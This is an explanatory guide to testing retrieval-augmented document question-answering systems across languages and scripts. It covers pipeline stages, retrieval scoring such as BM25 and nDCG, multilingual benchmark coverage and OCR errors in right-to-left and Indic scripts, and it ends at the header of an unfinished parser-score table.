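# Testing AI document and retrieval systems across languages and scripts

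## How document and retrieval systems work, and how they are scored

A document question-answering system uses a collection of documents, such as contracts, reports or scanned forms, to answer questions in ordinary sentences. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages or pages that seem relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. The search step gives the model material that was not in its training data, such as an organisation's private files, and lets the user check an answer against a particular page.

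A RAG system is a chain of separate programs, each of which can handle one language well and another badly. The user sees only the final answer, so to find out why a system that works in English fails in Thai, a tester has to know what each program does.

### One question, step by step

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a contract in which someone has struck out a delivery deadline of ninety days and left sixty in its place. The paper also describes a complete pipeline, so its settings can be used to follow what happens when a manager asks how long the supplier has.

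The first step is document parsing, which turns a page image or PDF into machine-readable text with its layout and reading order. A digital PDF often already contains its text, but a scan is only a picture, so the parser has to recognise the characters in it, a task called optical character recognition (OCR). Layout also matters because the position of text on the page shows, for instance, which value on a form belongs to which label, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Document Intelligence in the Era of Large Language Models*.

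Next the system splits the text into chunks, the passages it will search. Sun and colleagues limit each chunk to 256 tokens (a token is the unit in which language models process text, often a piece of a word) and cut only at natural boundaries, such as the end of a section or a table. The delivery clause may therefore stay whole.

The system then builds an index. Before any query arrives, it computes and stores the data for each chunk that the search method will compare with queries. In this pipeline, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When the manager asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the system fetches the 100 chunks whose vectors are closest.

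A reranker then takes the question together with each of the 100 candidates and keeps the best ten. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) explain in *Bridging Language Gaps*, a survey of search across languages, that the work is split this way to limit computation. A model that encodes queries and documents separately can process the documents once, in advance. A model that reads a query and document together judges relevance more precisely, but it must run again for every pair, which is practical for 100 chunks but not for a million. Finally, a language model, here GPT-5, receives the question and the ten chunks and writes the answer.

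Some newer systems let a model control the search, so it can look at the first results, rephrase the query and try again. They still rely on the same parser, index and search method.

### Matching words, vectors and page images

BM25 is a classical search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, with rare words weighted more. For each query word that occurs in a text, it adds this amount to the text's score:

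w × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length) + tf)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and w is larger for words that few texts contain. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much long texts are penalized for their length. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, report that k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances. With k₁ at 1.5 and a text of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 0.40 of its weight to the score, two add a total of 0.57 and ten a total of 0.87, so each repetition adds less than the one before. A text that contains none of the query's words scores zero, so if the manager types "delivery deadline", BM25 does not find a clause that says the supplier "shall furnish the goods".

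Embedding models can bridge that gap because they compare meanings. A single-vector model compresses a whole chunk into one vector. Search is fast and the index is small, but the vector can lose details when a chunk covers several topics. A multi-vector (late-interaction) model keeps one vector per token, which makes the index much larger. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up the similarities of these best matches to score the chunk.

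A visual retriever is an embedding model that indexes the page image directly, without extracting text. ColPali, the model that made the approach popular, divides the page into small patches and keeps a vector for each one, which preserves information about tables, charts and columns. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of visual retrieval, found that 18 of the top 20 systems on ViDoRe-v3, a leaderboard for finding page images in English and French, were multi-vector models like ColPali. The best single-vector model scored 57.78 with 8.14 billion parameters, while a multi-vector model with 4.80 billion scored 61.54. Submitters ran their own configurations, so the margin is rough, and results in English and French are weak evidence of how these models perform in Thai or Amharic.

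A model that skips text extraction still has to recognise letters in the pixels. According to Yan and colleagues, models do this worst in languages with little training data and in non-Latin scripts. They mention the joined letters of Arabic, the fused consonants of Indian scripts, and dense Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters at low resolution.

### What changes from one language to another

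Differences between languages in script and writing direction mainly make the page harder to read, and differences in word boundaries and inflection make it harder to match words. Writers of different languages also organise their texts differently, which affects how well a text splits into chunks.

Script comes first. Hindi uses Devanagari, and a parser or visual retriever that learned mostly from Latin letters may misread it.

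Arabic runs from right to left, but numbers inside an Arabic sentence run from left to right, as the lecture slides for *Introduction to Information Retrieval* note. A single line can therefore contain both directions, and a parser can get every character right but put them in the wrong order.

Word boundaries are a problem for any method that matches words. Thai has no spaces between words, so software has to decide where each one ends before BM25 can count them. According to the Stanford NLP Group's textbook page *Tokenization*, every method of doing this sometimes makes mistakes. German has a milder form of the same problem because it writes compounds as one word. A search for "Linguistik" will miss "Computerlinguistik" unless the system splits the compound.

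Plain BM25 treats inflected forms of a word as unrelated words. In Finnish, for example, it finds no connection between "talo" (house), "talossa" (in the house) and "taloista" (from the houses). The standard remedy is stemming, which cuts words down to a common root. *Tokens and Terms*, a textbook chapter, gives an English example in which a search for "orienteering" also finds "orienteers". Stemming is far less necessary in English than in Finnish.

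Document structure also varies across languages. A German court judgment states its ruling first and then gives the reasons, while an English one usually ends with the outcome. If a system cuts both into chunks of the same size, the chunk containing the ruling will include different surrounding text in each.

In monolingual retrieval, the query and the documents are in the same language, such as a Thai question about Thai contracts. In cross-lingual retrieval, they are in different languages, such as a Thai question about English contracts. BM25 cannot do cross-lingual retrieval without help because the query and the document share hardly any words. Goworek and colleagues describe the usual solution as translating either the query or the documents. Multilingual embedding models are instead meant to place texts from all their languages in one shared space, so that a Thai question is close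 to the English clause that answers it. The language model then writes its answer in Thai, and the manager may be unable to check it against the English source. A system can do well at one task and badly at the other, so a retrieval score for "Thai" means little unless the tester says which task it measures.

### Scoring a ranked list

To score the search step, a tester needs a set of questions and, for each one, the evidence page, which contains the information needed to answer it. The system returns a ranked list of pages, and the score depends on the evidence page's position in that list.

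Top-k accuracy is the share of questions whose evidence page is among the first k results. It ignores position within those results, so a page ranked first counts the same as a page ranked tenth in top-10 accuracy.

nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top. Each relevant result at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the total for a perfect ranking. If testers grade relevance on a scale, a more relevant result adds more. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, justify the discount on the grounds that users are less likely to examine a document the further down it appears.

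Suppose a question has one relevant page and the system ranks it third. Top-1 accuracy for that question is 0 and top-5 accuracy is 1. nDCG@10 is the score for a page at rank 3, 1/log₂(4) = 0.5, divided by the score for a perfect ranking, which puts the page first, 1/log₂(2) = 1. The result is 0.5. If the page were at rank 10, nDCG@10 would be 0.29, and at rank 11 it would be 0.

Two systems can have the same average nDCG@10 but differ in how often they retrieve the right page. Suppose one system ranks the right page first for half the questions and leaves it out of the top 10 for the other half, while another always ranks it third. Both have an nDCG@10 of 0.5, but top-10 accuracy is 0.5 for the first system and 1 for the second. If the language model receives ten pages, only the second system always gives it the evidence. For RAG, the most informative value of k is the number of results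 the answering model receives.

Definitions also vary between papers, so two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided by the logarithm of the rank itself, and on that formula the page at rank 3 would score 0.63. For questions that need several pages, one common measure, recall@k, gives partial credit for finding some of them. Yan and colleagues report that Double-Bench, a document search benchmark in six languages, counts a hit only if the evidence for every step of the question appears in the top k.

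The written answer needs its own score. Sun and colleagues used a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide whether each answer was correct, and separately measured whether the retrieved chunks contained the evidence. With both scores, evaluators can tell a failed search from a good search followed by a bad answer.

### Why an early error limits every later stage

In the contract example, the OCR recognises every character correctly but drops the strikethrough, so the clause reads "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". Even if chunking, search and reranking all work perfectly, the language model receives a clause with two deadlines and no sign of which one applies. The model attributed the two deadlines to "drafting errors" in the contract.

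Each stage works only with what the previous one passed on. Yan and colleagues note that a reranker can only reorder the candidates that the first search found. If the 100 candidates include the evidence page for 80% of questions, even a perfect reranker can bring it into the top ten for at most 80%. The answer is slightly less constrained, since a language model may know a public fact from training, but it can't fall back on training for a private contract.

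Sun and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors on 570 difficult documents, including very wide pages, tables that continue onto the next page and old books. They ran the same pipeline on OCR output and on a perfect transcription. Answer accuracy was 73.54% with the OCR text and 89.76% with the perfect text, a gap of 16.22 points. Changing the later stages did little to close the gap. It was 16.72 points with a different chunking method, and the pattern across document types held when they replaced the embedding model with BM25 or another embedding model.

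Some errors harm answers more than others, so a parser's character score is a poor predictor of answer accuracy. On pages with watermarks, average OCR accuracy was 80.5% and answer accuracy was 90.2%, because the language model could fill in damaged words from the surrounding text. On pages where bold type, colour or strikethrough carried meaning, OCR accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but answer accuracy was only 52.8%.

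Mistakes in chunking and search propagate in the same way. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts wrong answers by the stage that caused them, and missed retrieval was among the most frequent causes. When the researchers retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the answering model, errors from the early stages fell significantly, while errors in writing the answer stayed about the same. They found no chunking errors on one dataset because annotators had prepared its passages by hand as self-contained paragraphs, so testing on it cannot reveal faults in how a system splits real documents.

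Systems that search repeatedly can recover some of these losses. Yan and colleagues report results on VisDocAgentBench, an English test with 120 questions, for a GPT-5.6 agent that could search repeatedly and open the pages it found. Without repeated search, the share of relevant pages it ranked first fell by 8 to 9 points. Without the ability to open pages, that share fell by 16 points when the agent searched page images and by 22 when it searched OCR text.

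## Which languages the existing benchmarks cover

Before testing a system in a new language, a tester should find out what others have already measured in that language. Published results can narrow the choice of models and show which stages nobody has tested. If a benchmark lists Thai, for example, the tester also has to check whether it covers parsing, monolingual retrieval or cross-lingual retrieval.

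Who wrote the questions also matters. A native question, written in the language by someone who speaks it, reflects how its speakers ask for things. A translated question can carry over the phrasing of the original. A question that a model writes while looking at a page can reuse the page's words, which makes the page easier to find.

The table below follows the order of the pipeline. For parsing, *MORE* (2026) gives separate scores for dozens of languages, *MDPBench* (2026) adds photographed pages, and *Dr. DocBench* (2026) concentrates on difficult expert documents. Most of the detail on searching page images comes from *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zuo and Sun, 2026), which reviews 42 benchmarks. Three sets from August 2026 cover Korean reports (*KoViDoRe*; Choi, Song and Sung, 2026), documents in Luxembourgish (*LëtzCross*,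 2026), and business and scientific pages in Russian and English (*BEAR-Bench*; Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Stage tested | Languages | Non-Latin scripts | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | Parsing | Dozens | Yes, e.g. Armenian, Cyrillic, Thai | Single pages | None needed |
| MDPBench | Parsing | Several | Yes | Single pages | None needed |
| Dr. DocBench | Parsing | At least 10, but 68% of pages are English | Yes, e.g. Arabic, Cyrillic, Japanese | Single pages | None needed |
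| MIRACL | Text search | 18 | Yes, e.g. Arabic, Telugu, Thai | Short passages | Human, by native speakers |
| MMTEB | Embedding models, including text search | Over 250 | Yes, many | Mostly short texts | Mixed, including human translations |
| MIRACL-VISION | Page-image search | 18 | Yes, as in MIRACL | Single Wikipedia pages | Human, from MIRACL |
| Jina-VDR | Page-image search | 20 | Yes, e.g. Bengali, Burmese, Thai | Mostly single pages | Mixed |
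| Nayana IR Bench | Page-image search | 22 | Yes, e.g. Kannada, Odia, Tamil | Mostly single pages | Machine-written |
| SeaDoc | Page-image search | 4 for documents, English for questions | Thai, Lao | Multi-page | Machine-written |
| VisR-Bench | Page search within one document, answers | 16 | Arabic, Japanese | Multi-page | Machine-written |
| Double-Bench | Page search, answers | 6 | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | Multi-page | Machine-written, checked by people |
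| KoViDoRe | Page-image search | 1 | Korean | Multi-page | Machine-written, corrected by people |
| LëtzCross | Page search | 1 for documents, 4 for questions | None | Multi-page | Include translations |
| ViDoRe V3 | Page search, answers | 2 for documents, 6 for questions | None | Multi-page | Human and machine-written, some translated |
| BEAR-Bench | Answers from a given page | 2 | Cyrillic | Single pages | Human |

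### Short passages: MIRACL and MMTEB

MIRACL, released in 2022, tests search over short Wikipedia passages in 18 languages, ten of which use a non-Latin script. Native speakers read the opening of an article, wrote a question that it raised but did not answer, and judged whether the passages returned by several search systems answered it. MIRACL only tests searches where the question and the passages are in the same language.

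Relying on Wikipedia is also the benchmark's main limitation. The text is clean and already extracted, so a MIRACL score doesn't measure how well the parser works. MIRACL-VISION keeps the questions but replaces the passages with images of Wikipedia pages, so systems have to read the page itself. However, Choi and colleagues point out that Wikipedia differs a lot from the structured, visually complex documents people search in practice.

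*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It extends MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, whose leaderboard has become the standard place to compare embedding models. Contributors to the open project, including native speakers of many languages, submitted the tasks, and at least one of the main contributors reviewed each one. Submitters also had to run two multilingual models on each task. If the scores were close to random, close to perfect or roughly the same for both models, reviewers looked for faulty data or code.

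Search is only one of MMTEB's ten kinds of task. Others include classification, clustering and bitext mining, which means matching sentences with their translations. MMTEB covers more than 1,000 languages if bitext mining is counted. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage leans towards well-resourced languages and that the others appear mainly in bitext mining and classification. A model that can match translated sentences may still be poor at finding the paragraph that answers a question, so MMTEB is of little use to RAG developers for many of these languages.

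*MMTEB* has far more tasks in English than in other languages, with 303 in English, 58 in German and 38 in Hindi, the eighth-best covered language. Of these, 92 of the English tasks and 10 of the Hindi tasks test retrieval.

The multilingual leaderboard uses only part of this collection. Enevoldsen and colleagues first removed machine-translated datasets, datasets with unclear licences and highly specialised datasets, which left 343 tasks. They then repeatedly dropped the task whose scores they could best predict from the remaining tasks, unless that would have removed a language from a task category. This left about 130 tasks. They kept human translations, and they warn that this may favour models trained on English or on translated text.

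### Multi-page documents

Benchmarks that test whole documents cover far fewer languages than those that test passages. Of the 42 page-image benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 28 are entirely in English. Eight of the other 14 include documents in a non-Latin script, and only five of those eight consist mostly of multi-page documents. Together, these five cover Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Lao and Thai. In the review, Hindi, Bengali and Russian appear only in collections of mainly single pages.

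Coverage is narrower than even this short list suggests. The Thai and Lao documents belong to SeaDoc, whose questions are all in English. It can show whether a system finds the right Thai page for a question in English, but not for one in Thai.

Benchmarks that cover more languages also tend to have weaker designs. Zhang and colleagues scored each benchmark out of 24 on features such as whether it keeps documents whole and whether anyone looked for all the relevant pages. ViDoRe V3 scored highest, at 21, but its documents are only in English and French. Jina-VDR, with 20 languages, scored 9, and Nayana IR Bench, with 22, scored 13. The score adds up design features and does not rank quality, so a low total is no reason to ignore the only benchmark that includes Burmese, but testers should probably put less trust in small differences in that benchmark's results.

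Double-Bench is the clearest exception, with a score of 20 and six languages. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, collected 3,276 documents averaging 22 pages and used GPT-4o to write most of the 5,168 questions. A second model searched for every page that answered each question, and human annotators corrected 8% of the resulting labels. Double-Bench therefore provides multi-page testing in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. But people checked the questions and did not write them, and Shen and colleagues list as a limitation that relying on language models may not capture the full variety of ways people look for information.

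KoViDoRe has 706 questions over 6,729 pages of Korean reports, with an average of nearly three relevant pages per question. A Korean language model wrote the questions, and annotators rephrased the unnatural ones. Choi and colleagues kept a page as relevant only if two separate automatic steps agreed on it. They concede that this may have excluded cases where the relevant pages were hard to identify, so a system may score higher on KoViDoRe than it would on questions from actual Korean users.

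VisR-Bench covers 15 languages besides English, of which only Arabic and Japanese use a non-Latin script. According to *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026), each question comes with its document, and the system has to find the one evidence page inside it. This is much easier than finding a page among thousands of documents, so Zhang and colleagues left benchmarks of this type out of their review.

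The older summary, that multi-page tests exist only for languages in the Latin script, is out of date. Among the multilingual benchmarks in the table, however, the human-written questions about multi-page documents still cover only documents in Latin scripts. M4DocBench may be an exception, since it has multi-page documents and questions in both English and Chinese, but it contains only 158 questions in total. Single-language datasets are a better place to look for tests in other scripts. JDocQA, a Japanese dataset from 2024, has human-annotated questions about PDF documents, although it is designed for answering questions about a given document, not for searching a collection.

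Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the 42 benchmarks began with real users' search queries, and it is in English. In ten of the 14 benchmarks that cover languages other than English, the person or model writing the question had already seen the page or passage that answers it. ViDoRe V3 is one of the few designed to avoid this, and its human question writers worked from summaries instead of pages.

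### How much data each language gets

A benchmark can list many languages but have little data in some of them. *Dr. DocBench* has 3,083 pages in English and 74 in Japanese. Its overall score therefore mostly measures performance on English, and failing on every Japanese page would lower a parser's score by at most about two points.

Averages by script can also mislead. *MORE* puts Thai and Telugu in one script group, although the same parser scored about 98 out of 100 on Thai and about 62 on Telugu. A tester should look for the language's own row.

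Russian appears in many benchmarks, but they provide little evidence of how well models reason over dense Russian business and scientific pages. CC-OCR V2 covers 32 languages, but none of its 2,000 document questions requires reasoning over a page in Russian. The multilingual TIU-Bench has only ten Russian document samples. Chubarova and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with 618 questions in Russian and 382 in English. Thirteen technically trained annotators each wrote one question per page image.

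Every model tested on BEAR-Bench did worse in Russian than in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best, scored 83.0% in English and 70.2% in Russian. Some of that gap comes from differences between the pages. The English business pages come largely from filings with the US securities regulator and the Russian ones from Russian disclosure sites, and questions about business pages make up 57% of the Russian set but 47% of the English set. BEAR-Bench is therefore good evidence of how well a model handles Russian documents of this kind, but rougher evidence of how much it loses by switching language. It also gives the model the right page from the start, so it doesn't test search.

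### When a stable ranking rests on one dataset

A leaderboard can hide how little evidence supports its results for a language. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) examines this problem for Slavic languages, using a December 2025 snapshot of MTEB's multilingual leaderboard. The study covers 12 languages and eight kinds of task, or 96 language-task pairs.

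They started with a common check on a leaderboard, which is whether the order of the models stays the same when the method changes. They combined the scores from the available datasets in 15 ways, using five ranking methods and three ways of weighting the datasets. If the same model comes first every time, its lead looks solid. With only one dataset, however, there is nothing to combine, so all 15 methods must give the same order and their agreement is not evidence that the ranking is reliable.

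The researchers gave each model a consistency score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it came first under every check. In retrieval, LaBSE-ru-turbo scored 1 in Slovenian, Croatian, Macedonian, Polish, Slovak and Ukrainian, each of which had only one dataset. Four languages had two retrieval datasets. The model bilingual-embedding-large led in three of them (Serbian, Bulgarian and Czech), and jina-embeddings-v3 led in Russian with 0.99. Someone choosing a model for Polish would therefore see a higher top score than for Russian, but it would be based on weaker evidence.

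Another dataset adds little information if it ranks the models almost the same way as an existing one, for instance because both draw on similar texts. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues put two datasets in the same group if the correlation between the models' scores on them was above 0.9. They then sorted the 96 pairs into five evidence levels. The counts below come from adding up their results for each task.

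| Evidence level | Datasets available | Language-task pairs | Evidence Strength Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None | 38 | 0 |
| E1 | One | 35 | 0.30 |
| E-SC | Several, all in one correlated group | 6 | 0.23 |
| E-RS | Several, none correlated | 10 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| E-RS+DS | Several, in at least two groups, with some correlated | 7 | 0.83 to 0.85 |

So 73 of the 96 pairs had at most one dataset. All seven pairs at the highest level were in bitext mining. For retrieval, which matters most to a RAG system, two languages (Bosnian and Belarusian) had no dataset, six had one and four had two.

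The last column is the researchers' attempt to put a number on the evidence:

Evidence Strength Score = ¼ × (A + Div + RS + DS)

Write n for the number of datasets and q for the number of groups left after merging the correlated ones. The four parts are:

- A, availability, is n/5, up to a maximum of 1. Five datasets count as enough.
- Div, diversity, is q/n, the number of groups divided by the number of datasets.
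- RS is 1 if there are at least two groups, so that it makes sense to compare ways of combining datasets. Otherwise it is 0.
- DS is 1 if there are at least two groups and at least one of them holds several datasets. A tester can then swap one dataset for a similar one and see whether the ranking changes. Otherwise it is 0.

Slovenian has one retrieval dataset. Availability is 1/5 = 0.2, diversity is 1/1 = 1, and the other two parts of the score are 0. The score is the average of the four parts, (0.2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.30.

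For bitext mining, Slovenian has three datasets, all in one group. Availability is 3/5 = 0.6 and diversity is 1/3 = 0.33. The other two parts of the score are 0 because there is only one group, so the score is (0.6 + 0.33) / 4 = 0.23.

### Problems with the score

Three similar datasets therefore score lower than one, because the formula gives a single dataset the full 0.25 for diversity, although it has nothing to be diverse from. If diversity counted as zero for a single dataset, its score would be 0.05 instead of 0.30. A redundant dataset adds little evidence but doesn't weaken the evidence already there, yet adding a second, correlated dataset lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.225, and it takes five correlated datasets to get back to 0.30.

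The formula also rewards some redundancy at the high end of its scores, although it was meant to penalise it. Five independent datasets would be better evidence than anything the study found, but they would score only 0.75 because DS requires some datasets to be similar enough to swap. Russian bitext mining, which has five datasets in just two groups, scores 0.85.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues label a score from 0.25 up to 0.4 "moderate" evidence and say it allows at least a partial check of stability, but a single dataset scores 0.30 and allows no such check. They label scores of 0.6 and above "very strong", and two independent datasets are enough to reach that level, though few people would call the evidence for Czech retrieval very strong on the basis of two datasets.

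The researchers acknowledge some of these limits, describing the score as a heuristic that does not measure statistical confidence in the results. They set the threshold at five datasets because that is the smallest number that would allow at least three different selections from three groups, a practical reason that does not show five is enough. Raising the threshold to as many as ten hardly changed the order of the 96 pairs. The weights matter more. Increasing the weight of diversity from 0.25 to 0.60 moved scores by 0.15 on average, while the same change for availability moved them by 0.05, so diversity, the component with the clearest flaw, is also the more influential of the two.

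The score also leaves out details a tester would want, such as how many questions each dataset has, whether native speakers wrote them, and whether the texts resemble the organisation's own documents. For a deployment decision, the evidence levels are more useful than the score because the tester can read them directly from n and q. A language at E1 has one result, and the tester should look at the dataset behind it.

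The leaderboard snapshot has one Polish retrieval dataset and two Russian ones, but *MMTEB* lists 18 retrieval tasks for Polish and 16 for Russian. The leaderboard's filters explain at least part of the difference. They removed machine-translated and predictable tasks, so some tasks in the wider collection will be translated or repetitive. A tester working in Polish can still run the candidate models on the wider collection's Polish tasks, provided they check where each dataset came from and report the results for each dataset separately.

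## Testing whether the text is read correctly

Published scores cover few pages in most languages, so a tester usually has to check the parser on the organisation's own documents too. On Arabic, Hindi or Thai pages, a parser may store a line backwards, drop a vowel sign or read the columns in the wrong order, and the output can look normal to anyone who doesn't read the script.

### Right-to-left lines and columns

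Unicode, the standard that gives every character a numeric code, stores text in the order people read it. Numbers and Latin words inside a right-to-left line of Arabic or Hebrew keep their own direction, so software uses the Unicode bidirectional algorithm to work out where each character goes on screen. In a right-to-left paragraph, the algorithm puts Arabic or Hebrew letters on level 1 and numbers and Latin words on level 2. It reverses each level-2 stretch, then reverses the whole line.

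In this example, capitals stand for Hebrew letters:

- Stored: PAY 1,250 TO Siemens NOW
- After reversing the level-2 stretches: PAY 052,1 TO snemeiS NOW
- Displayed: WON Siemens OT 1,250 YAP

A Hebrew reader starts at the right edge and reads "pay 1,250 to Siemens now".

A parser sees the displayed line and must output the stored one. If it copies the characters from left to right, the amount and the company name come out correctly, but every Hebrew word comes out backwards. Reversing the whole line fixes the Hebrew but turns 1,250 into 052,1. Number ranges can also come out wrong. After Arabic letters, software displays the stored range 2024-2026 with 2024 on the right, so a parser that copies from left to right produces 2026-2024. In a Hebrew line, the same range keeps its left-to-right order. Dates, ranges and reference numbers therefore need a separate check.

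Parsers can also read columns in the wrong order. A two-column Arabic page starts with the right-hand column, but *MDPBench* found that two open parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and dots.ocr, often started with the left. Every sentence may be intact, but the end of one column then runs into the beginning of the wrong one.

*MORE* scores reading order separately. On pages in Arabic script, DeepSeekOCR scored 99.6 out of 100, dots.ocr 94.6, HunyuanOCR 89.4 and PaddleOCR-VL 76.8. The last three all scored 96.7 on the group containing Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Training for right-to-left text doesn't guarantee a high score, since HunyuanOCR's developers trained it on artificial right-to-left pages, according to the *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025). The Arabic-script scores come from only 28 pages, ten of them in Mazanderani, a language of northern Iran. The dots.ocr score also doesn't match the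 trouble that model had in *MDPBench*, so a tester whose reports have two columns should test on two-column pages.

### Lost marks, lookalike letters and invented words

Devanagari, the script of Hindi, writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant and often marks a nasal sound with a dot, and each sign has its own character code. *MDPBench* found that parsers tend to keep the consonants and lose the signs. For example, the name Arvind became "Aravid". Thai places vowels and tone marks above and below its consonants, and losing a mark can produce a different word. Without its tone mark, ป่า (forest) becomes ปา (to throw).

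Parsers also insert spaces into Thai words, which disrupts any later step that detects word boundaries. In Russian, they replace Cyrillic letters with identical-looking Latin ones. A proofreader can't see the difference, but a search for the correctly spelled word will miss the text. A short script that lists words mixing the two alphabets will find most cases. Sometimes a parser outputs the wrong language, as when dots.mocr, the successor to dots.ocr, turned Vietnamese text into Chinese.

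The hardest errors to spot are real words that aren't on the page. Modern parsers contain a language model, which can guess a blurred word from its context. *MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much parsers rely on such guessing by comparing accuracy on ordinary text with accuracy on the same kind of text with its characters shuffled. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the difference was 3.6 points on sharp images. Lowering the image resolution from 1288 to 448 increased it to 31.0 points, which suggests that the parser relies more on guessing when the image is less clear.

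They also ran CHAOS-Bench, a test from *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) that alters one character in two or three words on each page and measures what share of the altered words the parser copies faithfully. Their own parser did best, at 17.9%, and dots.ocr copied 3.0%. The altered words are meaningless, so the test is harder than reading ordinary documents, but surnames, part numbers and rare place names pose a similar problem.

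### Garbled text layers in PDFs

Many systems skip OCR when a PDF already contains text. This is quick and usually accurate in English. But a PDF stores characters as codes specific to its fonts, and software needs a table to translate them into Unicode. If the table is missing or wrong, the extracted text is garbled even though the page displays correctly.

Older Hindi documents often use fonts such as Kruti Dev, which store Latin letters and draw Devanagari shapes for them, so भारत (India) is extracted as "Hkkjr". Arabic PDFs may contain codes for the joined shapes of letters instead of the ordinary letters, or store each line in left-to-right display order instead of reading order. A scan can also have a hidden text layer left by old OCR software that did not support the script.

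The two benchmarks provide little evidence about this fault because they give parsers page images. *MORE* also filtered out PDFs with broken encodings when collecting its pages.

A tester can catch the worst cases by measuring what share of the extracted characters belong to the expected script. For a Kruti Dev document the share is close to zero. A language detector catches some of the rest. In *MORE*, a detector identified the right language for 84.4% of the text samples from dots.ocr, which scored 94.5 on text recognition, and for 26.2% of those from MinerU2.5, which scored 27.1. The check needs no reference transcription, so it is a useful first test in a language nobody on the team reads, although it can't detect a wrong digit.

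### Normalised edit distance

To score a parser, a tester compares its output with a correct transcription. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, and papers usually report

score = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

so that 1 is a perfect match. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

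Take the Hindi phrase अरविंद का पता ("Arvind's address"). It has 13 codes, counting each vowel sign, the nasal dot and the two spaces.

| Parser output | What is missing | Edits | Score | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| अरविद का पता | The nasal dot | 1 | 1 − 1/13 = 0.92 | 2 of 3 |
| अरवद क पत | The dot and all three vowel signs | 4 | 1 − 4/13 = 0.69 | 0 of 3 |

The parser got every word wrong, so its score of 0.69 does not mean that it read about two thirds of the phrase. The score also depends on the unit. If the tester counts a consonant and its signs as one letter, the phrase has nine units and the first output scores 0.89.

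Errors in letter order can make recognition look worse than it is. The Arabic word سلام (peace) has four different letters, and if a parser stores them backwards, the edit distance is 4 and the score is 0, even though it recognised every letter. A very low score on a right-to-left page may therefore come from a simple ordering fault that a programmer can fix.

A long page can get a high score despite a serious error. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-character financial page that scores 0.999 even though the parser reads the amount 18,650 as 18,850. Testers need to count separately how many amounts, dates and names the parser got exactly right.

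Some differences between two texts aren't errors. The Thai vowel ำ can be written in Unicode as one code or as a pair of codes that looks the same, and Arabic letters have alternative codes for their joined shapes. Unicode's compatibility normalisation (NFKC) converts such variants to a common form, so the tester should apply it to both texts before scoring. It also turns ² into 2, so it is safer in the scoring script than in the index.

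### *MDPBench*: whole pages, most of them photographed

*MDPBench*, released in March 2026, contains 3,400 images made from 850 digital pages in 17 languages (counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately). Each page was printed or shown on a screen, then photographed twice indoors and once outdoors. The images include the original pages and these photographs, some of which show bent or wrinkled paper, glare, shadows or odd angles.

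The parser gets the whole page and no hint about its language. For each page, the benchmark averages the scores for the elements on it, such as text, tables and formulas, and then averages the page scores. The more common method first averages each type of element across all the pages. With that method, if a language's pages contain only three or four formulas in total, those formulas could account for a large part of its score.

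Across the 23 systems tested, scores averaged 17.8 points lower on photographs than on digital pages, and 14.0 points lower on non-Latin than on Latin scripts. The drop on non-Latin scripts varied widely between systems, with dots.mocr losing 2.5 points and MinerU-2.5-VLM losing 35.6.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 86.4. It scored higher on Arabic, 89.4, so a non-Latin script isn't always harder for a given model. It scored only 74.8 on Japanese, which was difficult for every system. Recognising the characters is probably only part of the problem, because dots.mocr had a normalised edit distance of just 0.071 on cropped blocks of Japanese text but scored 75.0 on whole Japanese pages.

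MinerU-2.5-VLM scored 1.3 on Arabic and 78.4 on English. It found the blocks of text on Arabic pages but couldn't read them. Its layout score was 89.2 for Arabic, slightly above its 84.8 for English. A tester who only looks at the boxes a parser draws on the page would miss this failure.

### Newer parsers have closed much of the gap

Those averages describe the systems of early 2026, and the best parsers have improved since. The highest score is now 88.8, by Alibaba's OvisOCR3, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. Xia, Li and colleagues describe the model in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026). It scored 89.5 on Latin scripts and 88.0 on non-Latin ones, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 23.7 for its predecessor, OvisOCR2. It scored 93.0 on digital pages and 87.4 on photographs.

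*PolyOCR-Venus* gives separate scores for each language, and the table below takes some of them, with MinerU-2.5-VLM added from *MDPBench*.

| Parser | English | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Russian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
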